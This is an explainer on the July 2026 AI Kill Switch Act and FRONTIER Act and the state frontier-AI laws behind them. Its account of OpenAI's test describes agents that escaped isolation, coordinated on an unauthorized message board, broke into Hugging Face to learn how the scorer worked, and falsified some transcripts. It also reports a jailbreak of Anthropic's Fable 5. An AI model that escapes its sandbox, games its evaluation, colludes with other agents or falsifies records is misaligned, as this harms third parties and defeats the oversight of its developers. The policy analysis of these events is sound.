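# The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act of July 2026

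## American rules for powerful AI before June 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) are bills on the most powerful artificial intelligence systems, introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require large AI providers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require published safety plans, audits, federally licensed outside assessors and reports of serious incidents. It also contains its own emergency power. Neither bill had become law by the end of November 2026.

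States began to regulate powerful AI systems before Congress did. The FRONTIER Act takes much of its vocabulary from statutes in California, New York and Illinois. The shutdown requirement draws on a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

### What counts as a frontier model

A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI model that is trained on a broad body of data and can be adapted to many tasks. "Frontier model" is a loose term for the most capable foundation models at any given time. That is too vague for a statute, so American legislators have mostly defined the term by the number of calculations used in training. In all three state laws, a frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, meaning calculations such as additions and multiplications. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures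 Act* includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

An Nvidia H100, a standard data-center chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 10^15 such operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need 10^11 seconds, or nearly 3,200 years, to reach the threshold. Twenty thousand chips running at full speed would take about 58 days.

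The amount of computation used to train a model is a stand-in for how dangerous the model is. It is practical because developers can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. More computation has generally produced more capable models. A high threshold also leaves out universities and small firms without the statute having to list them.

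Computation is an imperfect stand-in for risk. In October 2025 the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, with other major labs likely to cross it soon. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below it, although the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, had found them far easier to hijack, or to talk out of their safety rules, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Better training methods could also yield riskier models with less computation. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), legislators wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology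 must report each year on whether the thresholds are still appropriate.

Other bills set their thresholds in dollars. Michigan's House Bill 4668, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, has no computing threshold and would cover anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. The AI Kill Switch Act also uses a dollar figure, based on the market price of the computing power used to develop a system. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to reach a threshold based on a fixed number of operations, but a model of a given size can fall below a dollar threshold that once covered it.

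### Weights, and who holds them

Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Running the trained model to get outputs is called inference, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do it.

A company can keep a model's weights on servers it owns or rents and let customers send requests over the internet. Because the model runs on machines the company controls, the company can suspend an account or stop serving the model altogether. A company can also publish the weights, as DeepSeek does, and users can then download a copy, modify it and run it on their own machines. The developer can remove the file from its website, but it can't recall the copies. It can't recall stolen copies either, which is why the state laws require developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights.

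This difference helped defeat the first American attempt at a kill switch. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to have a full shutdown capability before training a covered model. Critics called the requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked for rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do.

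### The three state laws

After the veto, a panel of academics called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published an alternative, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. Its approach is known as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains it as a response to a dilemma for legislatures, since acting early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave the public exposed. So the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies get the means to check. The approach also has support on the free-market side. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

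Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's **SB 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four duties for developers: to publish a frontier AI framework, their written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks; to post a report before offering a new frontier model to others; to send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state; and to report critical safety incidents.

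New York's **RAISE Act** takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it on December 19, 2025, and signed a negotiated rewrite on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten law, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file that names their owners and contacts.

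Illinois's **SB 315** also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties don't begin until January 1, 2028. It passed both chambers almost unanimously in May 2026, CBS News reported in *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. It is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, while the public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

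| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
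| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The laws have two tiers. Anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a basic report on it and disclose incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the "large frontier developers", must also write the frameworks and assess the risks of using their own models internally. In New York and Illinois, however, the main penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that failed to disclose an incident would break the law without facing that fine. Summaries sometimes conflate the tiers. Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025), for instance, describes SB 53 as applying to companies with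 more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is the test for the upper tier only.

All three states define a catastrophic risk in nearly identical words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Companies must report critical safety incidents, but an event generally qualifies only if harm has already happened. In the New York and Illinois texts, these incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, as well as loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights,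 if it causes death or bodily injury. The only incident that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company might therefore not have to report a model that escaped its test environment and broke into a stranger's computers without hurting anyone or deceiving anyone at the company.

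None of the three laws gives an official the power to order a model shut down. They require disclosure and impose fines on companies that fail to disclose or that break their own published plans. Developers offer the same models across the country, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws' shared template as a de facto national standard.

### Preemption and the White House

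Congress can decide whether that standard survives. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also expressly bar states from regulating a subject. Lawyers call this preemption. A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states demand more, as the federal minimum wage does, or a ceiling, which stops them from going further. Congress can even displace state rules without supplying any of its own. It considered doing this in 2025, when a budget package included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Negotiators cut the moratorium to five years before the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.

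President Donald Trump then signed an order in December 2025, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", that set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state statutes and authorized agencies to use discretionary funding as leverage against states. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *The White House's National AI Legislative Framework* points out that the order did not invalidate any state law. A president can direct federal agencies, but setting aside a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. When the Illinois law was signed in July 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini knew of no federal challenge to the California or New York acts, and thought the audit requirement might leave Illinois more exposed to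 one.

On March 20, 2026, the White House issued a National AI Legislative Framework, a set of recommendations to Congress with no legal force. It asked Congress to set one federal standard and preempt state laws that unduly burden innovation. The administration considered AI development an interstate business with national security implications and said states should not regulate it. States would keep their general laws on consumer protection, fraud and child safety, their authority over where data centers are built, and control over their own governments' use of AI. Republicans did not all agree on the details. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee offered her own 291-page draft, which would leave generally applicable state law in place, including the common law under which people sue for damages.

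All three state laws let a company meet some or all of its state duties by complying with a federal rule that the state has approved as equivalent. In California and New York, this covers incident reporting. In Illinois, it can cover the whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A weaker federal law would leave the Illinois duties in force unless Congress preempted them, and the FRONTIER Act has a preemption clause.

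In May 2026, the federal government imposed no duties on companies specifically for building frontier models. President Joe Biden had ordered developers in October 2023 to report training runs above 10^26 operations, the figure that the states later adopted, to the Commerce Department, but Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. CAISI tested models, but no statute required developers to submit them. The think tank Third Way notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models* that California, New York and the European Union regulate frontier developers, while the federal government does not. Developers were still subject to general laws. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission used its existing powers to demand information from seven technology companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and xAI, about how their chatbots treat children.

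### How a House bill becomes law

Congress would have to create any federal duty. Sponsors of a bill may first circulate a discussion draft, which has no formal standing, as Obernolte and Trahan did in June 2026. A House bill formally begins when a member introduces it and it receives a number starting with "H.R.", for House of Representatives. The Speaker refers the bill to one or more committees, and most bills get no further. A committee that takes up a bill may hold hearings and then a markup, a session in which members vote on amendments and on whether to send the bill to the full House.

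A bill passes the House by a simple majority, or by two thirds under a fast procedure that leadership uses for bills with broad support. The Senate must then pass the same text. A single senator's objection can force a vote on ending debate, which takes 60 of the 100 senators, so a bill on a contested subject usually needs support from both parties. The bill becomes law if the president signs it or if two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Sponsors of small bills often attach their text to a large bill that Congress is bound to pass, as the backers of the 2025 moratorium tried to do with the budget package.

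Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not completed these steps by the end expires. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but it gets a new number and starts from the beginning. Lieu, Moran, Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bills in the Congress that ends on January 3, 2027, so they had a little over five months to pass them, including an August recess and a national election.

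## The draft bill and the two incidents that came before the July bills

Obernolte and Trahan published an earlier version of their proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026, seven weeks before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. In the weeks between, the Commerce Department used export law against two Anthropic models, which then went offline worldwide, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Lieu and Moran cited both events as evidence of gaps in federal law, and Trahan cited the break-in.

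### The Great American AI Act

According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would sign on to an AI bill that preempted state laws. Trahan wrote that she came to support one because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had shown to selected partners in April. Two Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California, joined them in releasing the draft. In an op-ed the same day, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough" and argued for one national standard.

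Only the first of the draft's four titles dealt with frontier models. The others covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists twelve existing bills that the sponsors incorporated into the draft, including two of Lieu's.

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* borrowed the states' computing threshold and, nearly word for word, their definition of catastrophic risk. It covered only developers that had trained a model above the threshold and had, together with their affiliates, more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers had to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they released it. They also had to report critical safety incidents to the director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, within 15 days. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death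 or serious injury, the developer had 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

The draft defined an incident more broadly than the states did. Its definition covered unauthorized access to model weights, a failure of a model's safety measures, and loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone got hurt.

The draft also required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. Twice a year, they would have to bring in a private assessor licensed by CAISI, called an independent verification organization, to check whether they were obeying the law and judge whether their safety measures were good enough. The measures would pass if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test sets no upper limit on risk, so a model with very large expected benefits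 could pass despite a real chance of disaster. The assessor would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risk.

An assessor who found that a developer's violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk had seven days to refer it to the US Attorney General. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance. The draft did not let any official order a company to suspend a model, but the sponsors added that power in July.

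The whistleblower section applied to employers of any size and, unlike the duties on developers, had no expiry date. It barred retaliation against current and former employees and contractors who reported violations of federal law on AI to a regulator, to Congress or to their own managers. A worker would complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Workers who won would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay, and damages. An employer could not use a contract or an arbitration clause to take away these rights.

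### The three-year bar on state laws

The draft bill would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defined development as what a developer does before making a model available. States would have kept their general laws, their common law, and their rules on how companies deploy and use AI.

In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Trahan's office sorted the affected state laws into two groups. The draft would preempt a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. It would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, making their main requirements national. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* noted that the bill itself makes no such distinction. In both cases, the state could no longer use its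 own statute. Its attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue under the federal law instead, but a suit by the US Attorney General over the same violations would pause the state's case.

The draft's bar on state laws would have begun on the day of enactment, but large developers would have had up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire assessors. California's framework requirement, already in force, could have lapsed for most of a year before the federal one replaced it.

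Opposition came within hours. The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the moment, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal standards a maximum instead of a minimum. His group had begun running advertisements against it in Trahan's home state that week. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify displacing state laws.

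The draft had opponents on the right and in industry too. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, calling preemption a "non-starter". It also quotes the leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union, who gave the bill a "hard no". NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the effort but objected that the audits could expose trade secrets. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that the government had the staff to enforce any of it. CAISI's budget was $15 million a year, and the draft would have authorized $100 million.

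Some criticism went further than the text supports. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws, but the draft expressly preserved laws of general application and rules on deployed products. Companies might still have argued in court that a particular child safety rule regulated development. The objection was much stronger for the frontier safety laws, which Trahan's office agreed the draft would displace. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee.

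### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, five days after the draft came out. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for general use, blocked most requests that could help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defending computer systems. Officials had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, one of them told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

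At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export.

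Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A Commerce regulation lets the department tell a specific company that it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The department can send such an "is-informed letter" without first publishing a rule, and it had often done so to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China.

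The letter treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas Commerce had previously counted only a model's weights or source code. It also treated remote use as an export, although Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting customers use software over the internet was not an export if they did not receive the underlying technology. The Remote Access Security Act, then before Congress, would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it. Mayer Brown found some public basis for the concern about foreign intelligence services but no precedent for a license requirement covering every foreigner in every country.

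The letter's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found and used to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks.

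Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Americans also lost access, and so did allied countries that had been using the models for cyber defense, as Axios noted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time a government's intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model.

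Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

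Anthropic's own later testing supported its factual claims. The company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. Commerce did not publish its own evidence, so outsiders had little to compare with Anthropic's results.

Others questioned the order's legality. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have it set aside. Members of Congress asked in a June 18 letter whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act (Office of Congressman Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law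 did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The restrictions ended in stages. On June 26, after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, which Anthropic described as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved partners. Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days. By then, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing and faster warnings about jailbreaks.

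Lieu and Moran saw a gap in legal authority. Their announcement, the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut the systems down, and Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process". Events support this view. Anthropic could turn its models off within hours, but the government had to use a statute about foreign access when its aim was to keep a model locked down. But a clearer statute would not have settled whether one narrow jailbreak justified the shutdown, because that depends on how much danger the law requires before an official may act.

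### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16 it announced that an intruder had entered part of its internal systems, and that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had conducted the entire attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials but apparently did not tamper with anything the site offers to the public. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know whose model was responsible. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, safety filters blocked the material, so they ran a Chinese model with published weights on their own machines.

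OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack and had switched off the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without open internet access, but they got out and entered Hugging Face's systems in search of material that would help them pass the test. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". A week later, it added that the unreleased model was a research prototype, which it had since deactivated and encrypted. It also said that the agents had used accounts on four other services.

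On the day of OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The two House bills followed on July 23.

The bills' sponsors drew different lessons from the break-in. Lieu's office stressed in its announcement that no law required developers to keep a working way to intervene when a system behaves dangerously. Moran had already introduced a separate bill in late June that would require developers to report safety incidents. Trahan told Nextgov, for *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, that there was a lack of "coherent federal standards that balance innovation and safety". She also called the break-in a preview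 of catastrophic risk.

The sponsors were working from OpenAI's first, preliminary account. Two fuller accounts appeared on August 26, one of them by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an unauthorized shared board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, more than 90 percent of the agents active on the board took part. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the task.

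The motive was to fool the test's scoring system. Each task required an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, but many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks. They had worked out how to produce the codes by cheating, and they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In July, OpenAI had said that they went to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents obtained the codes, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

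OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), fits this explanation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The company found that the research prototype had driven most of the attack and that GPT-5.6 Sol had played a smaller part. Lieu's office had named only Sol. This matters for the bill because its sponsors spoke of "deployed" models going rogue, and customers had never used the prototype.

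The outside investigation had limits. It covered mainly July 7 to 13, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators wrote that they had disclosed any important removals. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators checked, because the agents expected the scorer to read them.

OpenAI's timeline suggests that the company failed to recognize the need to stop its agents, a problem that comes before any question of a kill switch. One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed. The agents were inside Hugging Face by July 11. OpenAI could have stopped them then, but its monitoring did not raise an alarm until July 19, three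 days after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI began stopping the test runs that day and made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20.

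## What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The AI Kill Switch Act is 15 pages long, compared with 269 for the June discussion draft. Its sponsors presented it as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face, but the copy on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. The drafters therefore probably wrote the definitions without that attack in mind.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which created the Department of Homeland Security. That section contains the shutdown requirement, the power to order a shutdown, and a duty to report certain incidents to the department. The Secretary of Homeland Security would carry out nearly all tasks under the bill through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that protects civilian government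 networks and helps organizations such as power utilities and hospitals defend theirs.

### Which systems and companies the bill covers

A "covered technology" is an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million to rent by the hour at the going US price for cloud computing. The secretary determines the figure. The developer's actual spending doesn't matter, so a company that owns its data centers can't avoid coverage by showing that its costs were lower.

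If renting one H100 chip costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, enough to run 20,000 chips for about 104 days. The 10^26 operations in the state laws would take about 28 million chip-hours at full speed, or about 69 million at 40 percent of full speed, which is closer to what developers achieve. At that price, the federal and state tests would cover models of roughly the same size.

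Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the $100 million as the cost of training a system. The bill uses the word "developed", which could also cover failed runs, experiments and the computing power used to generate training data. The bill also doesn't specify which date's prices apply. If the secretary used current prices, the bill could stop covering a model already on the market as chips got cheaper.

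A "covered entity" must meet three conditions. It operates a covered technology or a system that incorporates one. It makes that technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it had at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. A very large company with a small AI business could therefore fall outside the bill. The state laws use the same figure but count all of a developer's revenue.

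The revenue test favors newcomers because it counts the previous year's revenue. A company that first sold a covered model in March 2027 would have had no revenue from it in 2026, so the bill would not cover the company until January 2028, however much it earned in 2027. For established companies, coverage depends largely on whether "such technology" means one system or all of a company's covered systems. Developers now replace their models every few months, so if each model had to reach $500 million separately, some successful models might never reach it in a calendar year.

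The bill covers systems that incorporate a covered technology, so it goes beyond the model developers that the state laws regulate. Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that she reads the bill as aimed at those developers and at the first firms to build systems on their models. A business that only uses software with ChatGPT built in isn't technically able to build a shutdown function, and Bhargava expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold.

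The bill exempts anyone who operates a covered technology, or offers it to others, only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. This exemption has very little effect under the current revenue test, since hardly anyone earns $500 million from purely non-commercial use. It would matter if the department lowered the thresholds.

The department could do that without going back to Congress. Within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward, the secretary must update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology by rule. The secretary has to consider:

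- the burden on small businesses;
- the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security, including hacking and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities;
- what the systems can do, how companies deploy them and how they make the weights available;
- any other factor the secretary finds relevant.

The secretary could change which companies and technologies the bill covers, and the only limit is that the exemption for non-commercial use must stay. A secretary could cut the revenue test to $50 million, replace it with a test of what a model can do, or raise it until no company qualified. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would also determine which incidents the bill covers, but the power to redefine extends only to companies and technologies, so changing the definition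 of an incident would take another act of Congress.

### Four abilities and a list of milder measures

A covered company would have to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference, so that the system produces no outputs for anyone, including the company's own staff;
- end users' access, which locks customers out but lets the company go on running the system itself;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the secretary has identified as posing a risk of a covered incident, a violation of law or a breach of the terms of service;
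- shut the system down.

A pattern of use might be a series of requests from many accounts for code to exploit the same software flaw. The bill doesn't explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. Shutting a system down may mean also taking the surrounding software offline, such as the programs that let a model browse the web or run code. It can't mean deleting the model, because a company that receives a shutdown order has to keep the weights.

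In writing the rule, the secretary must consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a set of responses to a credible risk of an incident, scaled to how severe and immediate the risk is. The mildest response is to throttle the system by slowing its outputs, limiting users' access or giving it less computing power. The company could also disable or restrict one of the system's capabilities. Stronger responses are suspending the system and shutting it down. The company could also move operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version, so that a bank, for example, could go back to last year's model while the company investigated the new one. The secretary must also consider whether any of these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

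Congressman Ted Lieu's office says the bill would require developers to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or fully shut down a system, but throttling is not one of the four abilities required in the bill's text. The secretary must consider throttling but could leave it out.

The bill does not require a company to use any of these abilities on its own initiative. It also sets no deadline for a shutdown to take effect and no testing schedule, though the department could add both by rule. Within 180 days of enactment, CISA would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. Since the mandatory rule is due 90 days after enactment, companies might have to build the capability three months before the government publishes advice on how to do it.

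### When the duties and powers would begin

These duties would not bind any company until the secretary imposed them by rule. Ninety days is very little time to do that, because a federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect, and the bill does not waive those steps.

CISA has missed a much longer deadline for a similar task. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which became law on March 15, 2022, required the agency to write a rule making companies report serious cyberattacks. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the statute's timetable: a proposal within two years and a final rule 18 months later, in the fall of 2025. In July 2026 the agency expected to finish in September, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects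 to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). On November 10 the rule was still waiting for White House review, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. A rule for a handful of AI companies should be easier to write than one for large parts of American industry, but 90 days still looks optimistic.

The agency is also short-staffed. It lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the Trump administration, and in September 2026 about 250 new hires were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). CISA had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data company Palantir, in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). The bill would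 make the director responsible for judging whether an AI system is out of control, but it authorizes no money for the work. By contrast, the June discussion draft would have funded CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body.

The secretary could probably order a shutdown before the rules are in place. The clause that grants this power lets the secretary act once a covered incident has occurred and does not mention the rules. The bill defines every term the clause depends on, and those definitions apply until the secretary changes them. A company could object that the government can't fairly order it to use a switch that no rule has yet required it to build, but that argument is stronger against a fine than against the order. Anthropic turned off two models within hours in June 2026 without any such rule.

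| Provision | When it would begin |
|---|---|
| Definitions of covered companies and systems | On enactment, with a first update due within 90 days |
| Power to order a shutdown | On enactment, on the most natural reading |
| Power to investigate and issue subpoenas | On enactment |
| Duty to maintain the four abilities | Under a rule due within 90 days |
| Duty to report incidents | Under the same rule |
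| Voluntary shutdown standards | Due within 180 days |

Until the rule took effect, the department could order a company to shut a system down after an incident, but the company would have no duty to report the incident to the department. Officials would have to learn of it from the press, a victim or a whistleblower, or through a subpoena.

### Four kinds of covered incident

A covered incident triggers the duty to report and permits an order. The bill lists four kinds and excludes anything that happens in structured testing:

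- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario.

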